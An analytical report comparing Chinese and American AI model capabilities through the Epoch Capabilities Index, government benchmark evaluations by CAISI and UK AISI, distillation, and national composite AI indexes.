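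Arena rankings also depend on which questions users ask. When two models both answer an easy question well, the vote between them is close to random, even if one is much better at hard problems. Arena therefore probably understates differences at the frontier. In early 2026, its top 15 models spanned about 46 points, which means users would be expected to prefer the first over the fifteenth about 57% of the time.

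### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses benchmark scores instead of votes. These scores are hard to compare because no two models have taken exactly the same set of tests, and a test that was hard in 2023 may be trivial now. The ECI addresses this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the general approach, which puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale.

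In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 145 should score 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same five-point difference in ECI therefore corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI.

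A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best fit the observed scores. It does not use a model's country, release date or training compute. Each published ECI is an average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

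The scale of Epoch AI's index is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is 3% better than one with 155. Differences between scores are meaningful, though. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time.

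Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so existing scores change. Grok 4 led Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by 2.4 points in the December 2025 version but by only 0.8 points in the data from 1 September 2026, although neither model had changed.

### Reading a lag in months

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American models that led the index since 2023 by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. People still quote this result, but its data end on 17 December 2025. The September data also show only American leaders through August 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic taking turns in first place. The December data, however, list Gemini 3 Pro, then the highest-scoring model, under both the United States and the United Kingdom because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

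For a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day when the best American model available scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time between the two days. Epoch AI calculates this for every day and averages the results.

The largest value, 14 months, is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

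That period also shows how a gap can shrink in points while it grows in months. On 2 November 2023 the best Chinese model, Yi-34B, had 117.0 points in the September data, nine fewer than GPT-4, which had 126.2 and had been out for just under eight months. On 7 May 2024 the gap was only three points, with DeepSeek-V2 at 124.6 and the best American model, a newer GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.6. But DeepSeek-V2 was still more than a point short of the original GPT-4, which was by then almost 14 months old.

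A lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the rate at which the best score was rising. That rate was about six points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and has been 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. A five-point gap therefore equals a lag of ten months at the earlier rate and a little over four at the later one. Points are better for comparing what two countries' models can do on the same day, while months are better for estimating how long an advantage lasts.

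### The best Chinese score

In the September 2026 data, the top American model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, which scores 162.5. The top Chinese model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, which scores 157.3. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, this gap of about five points means the American model could handle tasks about twice as long, though the conversion dates from 2025 and may not hold at this level.

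The day before Kimi K3 was released, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag by Epoch AI's rule was just over seven months. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model, the lag had grown to almost six months. A lag quoted for a single day therefore depends heavily on whether a Chinese company has just released a model, which is a good reason to prefer averages.

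In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. If Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on the day of that release, the gap was about 17 points and the lag about eight months. Both figures are probably too high, because the September data do not cover several models that Chinese companies have released since August, including GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On that assumption, the points gap would have more than tripled since July while the lag less than doubled, because the frontier was advancing faster.

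Small changes in the scores can also change the lag by months. On the December 2025 scores, no Chinese model had come within a point of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag on 17 December was eight months. On the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 is within a point of o3, and the lag for the same day is about six months. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 0.04 points higher, it would also have been within a point of the next American model, o3-pro, and the lag would have been a little over four months. The range of four to 14 months is therefore less reliable than it looks, and the seven-month average is more reliable than any value for one day.

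### Other ways to define the lag

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag under several definitions. A backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, so it requires a forecast.

Even the backward-looking lag is ambiguous, because a new model's score usually falls between those of two earlier models. Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, but lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so its lag is 5.3 months counted from the first and 4.4 months counted from the second. Fitting a line through each country's best models and measuring the gap between them avoids this choice, but hides any sudden change in the pace of progress.

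| Definition | Index | Lag for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the first American leader it fell short of | ECI | 4.4 months |
| Since the last American leader it beat | ECI | 5.3 months |
| Distance between the two countries' trend lines | ECI | 6.1 months |
| Until the Chinese trend reaches the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | ECI | 11 months |
| Since the nearest American leaders | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
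| Distance between the two countries' trend lines | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 months |

The choice of index matters at least as much as the definition. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, sets the weights of the tests in its index by hand, and scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it. If the trend lines continued, Chinese models would take the lead on that index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

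scaling01 prefers the ECI because it estimates the difficulty of each test from the data. That is a real advantage, but Epoch AI still chooses which tests to include, and a single scale cannot show that one model is better at coding and another at mathematics. If the question is which country's models are more useful in everyday office and programming work, the Artificial Analysis figure may be the more relevant one. For frontier capability in general, the ECI seems better. The US government, using its own tests, has estimated a lag of eight months.

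*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than comparing countries. The two comparisons overlap, since nearly all leading Chinese models have had open weights and the best American ones are closed. From January to May 2026, the best open models were four months and eight points behind on average. The four-month lag allows for uncertainty in the scores by counting an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated versions of the index. If an open model needed the higher central score to catch up, the lag would be six months, according to Epoch AI.

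### Problems with the tests

All of these lags are measured with benchmark scores. A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because many test questions are on the internet, but developers can also deliberately train on similar questions. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of optimising special variants of Llama 4 for leaderboards and possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed.

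Contamination distorts a comparison between countries only if it affects one country's models more. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. That would make the true lag of Chinese models longer than their lag on the ECI. The early results for Kimi K3 fit this. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, while Kimi K3's lag on the whole index was 4.4 months. This is only one test, and Kimi K3 may just be weaker at mathematics.

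Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot AI reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and 24 of them tested vision or agent tasks. The list included no tests of long documents or cybersecurity, and little advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35, but it is almost four points behind on the ECI. American developers pick their benchmarks too, and Stanford HAI states that it assumes company-reported scores are accurate. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

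Some of the questions are also faulty. Stanford HAI reports that up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure is probably too high, because its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be bad. The share in a whole benchmark would then be much lower.

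Benchmarks also saturate, usually within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Once most models score near the maximum, a large difference in capability produces a tiny difference in scores. By the ECI formula, models with 170 and 175 points would get 99.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91% in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2, although it is about six points behind on the ECI. On MMLU-Pro alone, China would appear to have caught up with the United States.

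A test that is too hard separates models just as badly. *DAYJOB* is a set of tax assignments from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. A model passes an assignment only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its attempts and the best Chinese model passed 1.6%, but this gap doesn't show a general American lead, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed only 0.8%. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and the French Mistral Large 4 all scored zero, so the test cannot rank them against each other.

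## Government tests, copied models and unreleased models

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, its own test results put the model about two months behind the best American ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model that month and put it eight months behind. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Most of the six-month difference comes from the choice of tests.

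### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks are held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the questions. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model translates a small program from one programming language to another, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new program passes. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Its makers call this set "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen the puzzles.

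| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
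| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 mainly on three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it averages 41% against GPT-5.5's 76%. On the other six tests, it averages 88% against 92%.

The near parity in mathematics is weak evidence of equal ability, because all three tests use problems from school-level competitions, the longest has only 58 problems, and the best models solve nearly all of them. Kimi K3's poor result on the much harder FrontierMath suggests that a gap remains.

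### Ability minus difficulty

CAISI combines the results with a simpler form of the item response theory behind the ECI. It rates single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slopes, so the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ depends only on the model's ability $\theta_i$ minus the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model rated one unit above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and a model rated one unit below has a 27% chance.

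The odds of success are the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing it, which works out to $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. When two models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}.$$

The stronger model's odds of solving a task are therefore higher by the same factor whether the task is easy or hard. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings, and a 200-point lead roughly triples them.

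DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, or about 12 times if every 200 points exactly triples the odds. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the factor could be from about 11 to 18.

Odds differ from probabilities, so GPT-5.5's lead in success rate depends on how often DeepSeek solves a task. GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, and about 61% of those that DeepSeek has a 10% chance of solving. On tasks that DeepSeek has a 90% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 can do at most ten percentage points better.

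The benchmark averages also make the gap look much smaller than it is. Calculated from overall scores, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about five times DeepSeek's on the cybersecurity test and less than five times on nearly all the others. The method predicts this when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has three tasks, and DeepSeek's chances on them are 1%, 50% and 99%, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5's chances would be 12%, 93% and almost 100%, an average of only 69%.

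A single ability score works less well when a model's strengths are uneven, as DeepSeek's are. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, so the size of the gap partly reflects a decision about which skills matter. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which DeepSeek does worst carry half the total weight. The full calculation uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which somewhat reduces the influence of those three.

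### Eight months or two

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when it was released. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It is 199 points behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale, which means Opus 4.6 has about three times its odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's report covers none of the three tests on which its model did worst. It could not have included PortBench, which is not public.

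The two software tests seem to be weak evidence that DeepSeek trained for public benchmarks. DeepSeek is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions anyone can download, and 34 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the held-out one. DeepSeek also trails badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

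The more likely explanation is that PortBench separates models better, since all four score between 73% and 81% on SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI and DeepSeek could both have tuned their models to public tests, which would produce the same figures, but the figures are no reason to single out DeepSeek.

### A government grading its rival

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article about the V4 Pro evaluation, says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one.

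Outsiders cannot check PortBench either. CAISI promised a detailed description of it, but publishing the questions would destroy their value as a held-out test.

CAISI has two replies to charges of bias. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and got the same result as DeepSeek had, so it is unlikely that CAISI set the model up wrongly.

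The GPQA check is the weaker of the two. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, while PortBench and the cybersecurity test require a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps. CAISI ran every model with the same standard agent software and a cap on the amount of text it could process. Using the same software treats the models equally, but a model might do better with software designed for it.

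CAISI also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including near parity in mathematics. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. In its next evaluation of a Chinese model, CAISI used the developer's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5% to 10%.

Political control over what CAISI publishes is a more serious worry than the choice of benchmarks. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to ask Lutnick about reports that the White House had removed two of the centre's leaders within months and blocked it from publishing some assessments. Khanna opposes the administration, and his letter does not prove the reports. But fixing the test suite in advance does not prevent selective reporting if officials can decide afterwards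 which evaluations to publish.

The eight-month figure seems to be an honest estimate, with a margin of a few months. It is close to Epoch AI's seven-month average on the ECI, and Epoch AI doesn't work for the American government.

### Tests since May

CAISI's next overall evaluation put a Chinese model closer to the frontier. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. CAISI's results therefore don't show a steadily widening gap, at least when measured in time.

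GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. American companies' models also differ on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, and Opus 4.8 is as far behind it as DeepSeek is behind Opus 4.8. Part of an apparent national gap on one test may reflect one company's particular strength.

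Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested only cybersecurity, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. But the two leading open-weight models in its tests were Chinese. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag behind the leading closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

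The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using different cybersecurity tests. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the higher figure less weight because its tests include fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to tune the set-up for them.

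Equal limits on text also do not account for price. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 DeepSeek attempts. The extra attempts might make up some of the difference on tasks where success is easy to recognise, but they would not help with a step that DeepSeek never manages.

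The British and American bodies then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack that takes over a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

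ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score is based only on this benchmark, so it is less certain than the scores of other models.

The gap in this skill may have narrowed within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that the model could build complete attacks without human help. They describe Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, as the first model to do so. The two models came about four months apart, but GLM-5.3 may not be equally good at it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stricter rules for open-weight models.

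Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), the model's ability to write attack code was more than double that of its predecessor. This confirms rapid progress in one Chinese series of models but does not measure how far that series is from American models.

China's state press reports a smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. If that figure is a ratio of Arena ratings, like Stanford HAI's 2.7%, it cannot be compared with a lag measured in months.

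Government testing based on unpublished questions is likely to become more common. In July, NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such tests are easier to keep secret with Chinese models than with American ones. CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it has to send the questions to servers it doesn't control. If American developers trained on those questions, their models' later scores would be too high, though there is no sign that this has happened.

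### Copied abilities

A held-out test keeps developers from training on its questions, but a model can still pass it with skills learned from a rival model's answers through distillation.

Within days of GLM-5.2's release, researchers at the software company Graphistry thought it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not reply to Axios. The accusation did not come from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose records of customers' use would be better evidence. Using a model's answers to train a competitor usually breaks its developer's terms of service but is not necessarily a crime.

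CAISI's scores are no better evidence that GLM-5.2 was trained on GPT-5.5's answers than that it was developed independently. GLM-5.2 performs like GPT-5.2, well below GPT-5.5, but this gap doesn't rule out copying, because a model trained on another model's answers usually ends up weaker than that model. GPT-5.5 appeared in April and GLM-5.2 in June, so Z.ai would have had about two months to collect answers and train on them. That is enough time to improve the last stages of training, but probably not to produce the whole model.

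Whether copying matters depends on what the test result is for. It makes no difference to what Chinese models can do now, because a user or an attacker gets the same abilities wherever they came from. But test scores may overstate what Chinese developers could build on their own. The right comparison would be with the model Z.ai would have built without American answers, which nobody can test.

Distillation also requires a large model to train, the chips to train it and engineers who know how. Companies in many countries can buy access to American models and could try to copy them, yet few outside the United States and China have models near the frontier. Copying might therefore explain some of why China is close to the United States, but it can hardly explain why China is ahead of nearly everyone else.

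American companies also build on Chinese models. According to The Decoder, the maker of the American coding tool Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. The company had permission, unlike one that distils a closed model against its owner's terms, but the attribution problem is the same. A database that assigns models to the developer's country would count Cursor's model as American, even though much of its ability came from a Chinese one.

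*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is only a month more than CAISI's estimated lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would not show that either measure had worked. A ban on distillation would also affect only new models, because existing ones keep what they have learned.

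### Models that the public cannot use

Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A comparison limited to models sold to the public would have left it out.

CAISI did test Mythos Preview, and the results show how much omitting it can matter. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, which was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 (40.7%), the best public American model in the comparison, and 36 points behind the restricted Mythos Preview (57.2%). On PortBench, omitting Mythos Preview makes almost no difference, since it scored 80.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview.

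A stronger model held back by an American company does not by itself make the public lag too short, because Chinese companies may hold models back as well. Suppose that American developers reach some level of capability at time $t_A$ and release the model after a delay $d_A$, and that Chinese developers do the same at $t_C$ after a delay $d_C$. The lag visible to the public is

$$(t_C+d_C)-(t_A+d_A) = (t_C-t_A) + (d_C-d_A).$$

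The true lag, $t_C-t_A$, is therefore the public lag plus $d_A-d_C$. If the public lag is seven months and both countries' developers wait three months, the true lag is also seven months. If American developers wait four months and Chinese developers wait one, the true lag is ten months.

Chinese developers probably release models sooner than American ones do. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a faster release cycle at Chinese laboratories and says that Z.ai's scores on public indexes directly affect its share price. Z.ai's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, so it has a strong reason to publish a good model as soon as it has one. If faster release is typical of Chinese developers, public comparisons understate the American lead, but nobody has published enough about release delays to estimate by how much.

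Government decisions can also remove a model from public comparisons after its release. Claude Fable 5, the top American model on the ECI in September 2026, came out on 9 June. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government allowed only citizens to use Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 starting the day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. An analyst who compared the models available to the public that week would have found a smaller American lead than one who compared all the models released by then, even though neither country's developers had become more or less capable.

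## Comparing the measures across countries and over time

China publishes the most AI papers, while the United States leads on models, computing power and the most-cited papers. The table compares six countries on these measures, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Country | Share of AI papers with a known country, 2024 | Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | Share of AI compute since 2022 | Best ECI score, December 2025 |
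|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.0% | 46 | 50 | 72% | 154.0 |
| China | 29.2% | 41 | 30 | about 10% | 145.3 |
| India | 12.4% | – | not listed | – | – |
| South Korea | – | – | 5 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 4% (ETO, 2019–2024) | – | 1 | – | 154.0, if Gemini counts as British |
| France | – | – | 1 | – | 134.9 |

Only the United States and China have a figure in every column. Their shares of compute leave about 18% for the rest of the world, including the other four countries. The scores all come from the December 2025 version of the ECI, so the French score is on the same scale as the others. It is the score of Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025. DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.3.

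### Countries that test the paper counts

India publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States, but it does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models from 2025. The chart shows only selected countries, which have 89 credits in total, while the full list had 95 models, so at least six models came from somewhere else. India could have made one or two of them, but that would still be far below the American total of 50.

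Europe is a better test than India because it leads the United States in papers by much more. It published about one and a half times as many AI papers as the United States in 2024, but Stanford HAI credits it with two notable models from 2025, one British and one French.

Part of Europe's shortage depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind's Gemini models, which Epoch AI lists under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Google made 12 notable models in 2025, and if all of them also counted as British, the United Kingdom could have up to 13 and would rank third. If Gemini counted only as British, the United Kingdom would have had the best model in the world in December 2025, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 152.0.

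South Korea's five notable models came mostly from LG, and single companies also account for much of the larger totals. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, and without them the United States would have about 31, compared with China's 30. Alibaba released 11 of China's models.

National totals can also change quickly when they depend on a few developers. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that Germany had the fourth-highest number of notable models in 2023. Stanford HAI counted none for Germany in 2025, though German research cannot have collapsed in two years.

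### How Stanford's composite index works

A composite index combines many indicators into one score, so a country's rank does not depend on a single measure. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is one of the best known. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. The 2024 edition covers 36 countries and sorts 42 indicators into eight pillars, such as research and development, the economy, and infrastructure.

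The tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100. The country with the lowest value gets 0, the country with the highest gets 100, and the others fall in between:

$$x = 100 \times \frac{\text{country's value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}.$$

In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country's investment was near zero, the United States scored 100 on this indicator and China scored about 12.

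The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team each gave every indicator and pillar a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. They also lowered the weights of pillars with poor data, so the weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The team considered education important but gave it only 2, partly because its data favour English-speaking countries.

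Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the index gives the indicator's real influence on the result:

| Indicator | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| AI papers and citations (four indicators) | 11.8% |
| Number and capacity of supercomputers (two indicators) | 8.8% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
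| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |

A country gains more points from publishing a national AI strategy than from making more notable models than any other country. Having a strategy is a yes-or-no indicator, so adopting one raises a country's score on it from 0 to 100 and its overall score by 4.4 points, as long as some other country has no strategy. In the 2023 ranking, only 4.6 points separated the United Arab Emirates in fifth place from Singapore in tenth.

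The tool also fills gaps in its data. About a tenth of the index comes from LinkedIn, including hiring and migration figures that cover only 69% of the countries. A country with no figure gets the median of the others, which overrates weak countries and underrates strong ones.

The infrastructure pillar measures supercomputers, internet speed and exports of semiconductor parts, but not data centres, an omission Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge. An index built this way can measure how much AI activity a country has, but it isn't designed to measure frontier capability.

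### What changes when the method changes

The newest edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extends the data to 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom. Another edition is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

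Outlook Business reports that India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024. But the earlier edition of the index ranked India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023, so the new edition lowered both countries' 2023 ranks by three places, to seventh and sixth. The most likely cause is the new method, since the team cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23 and the number of pillars from eight to seven, according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. Most of India's jump may therefore come from its lower starting point in the revised figures.

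The other widely quoted composite is the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started and The Observer now publishes. Its 2024 edition had 122 indicators, including public trust in AI and the quality of universities, grouped under implementation, innovation and investment (Puerta Pereira, 2025, *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*). For an older edition, the publishers weighted the parts after consulting experts, according to HIIT's *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index*.

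The Global AI Index combines scale (a country's total capacity) with intensity (its capacity relative to population or the size of its economy). Including intensity helps small, rich countries. In 2024 the United States scored 100, China 54, Singapore 32, the United Kingdom 30 and France 28, according to Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy*. The optional per-person view in Stanford's tool has a similar effect. On the 2023 data, it ranks Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third.

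Dividing by population is useful for measuring how far AI has spread through a society, but not for comparing frontier capability, because a given model is equally capable whatever the population of the country that made it.

The sixth and latest edition appeared in 2025, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*. It covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, and Taiwan News lists the top six as the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. India ranks 17th, one place below Taiwan, but third in Stanford's tool. The two indexes agree on first and second place, and their ranks for South Korea and the United Kingdom each differ by one place.

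The United Arab Emirates ranked 20th in the 2024 edition, according to the think tank Chatham House, and tenth in the 2025 edition. Some of the rise may be real, since the country has been investing heavily in AI, but the number of indicators also changed between editions.

An index with a different purpose can reverse the order. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion article in the telecoms trade publication Fierce Network, puts China first and the United States tenth. It ranks countries on their ability to turn AI into productive economic capability and keep control of the infrastructure, and it accepts that the United States dominates frontier AI and compute.

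### How weights decide between China and the United States

Three of the measures in the first table are enough to show the effect of weighting. Suppose the leader on each measure scores 1 and the other country scores its own figure divided by the leader's.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 1 | 0.41 |
| Notable models | 0.6 | 1 |
| Compute | 0.14 | 1 |

With equal weights, the United States scores 0.80 and China 0.58. Now let $w$ be the weight on papers, and split the rest equally between models and compute. China leads by 0.59 on papers, and the United States leads by an average of 0.63 on the other two. China comes first overall if

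$$0.59\,w > 0.63\,(1-w),$$

which means $w$ has to be more than about 52%. Someone who thinks papers deserve more than half of the total weight will conclude that China is ahead. Someone who gives them a third will conclude the opposite from the same figures.

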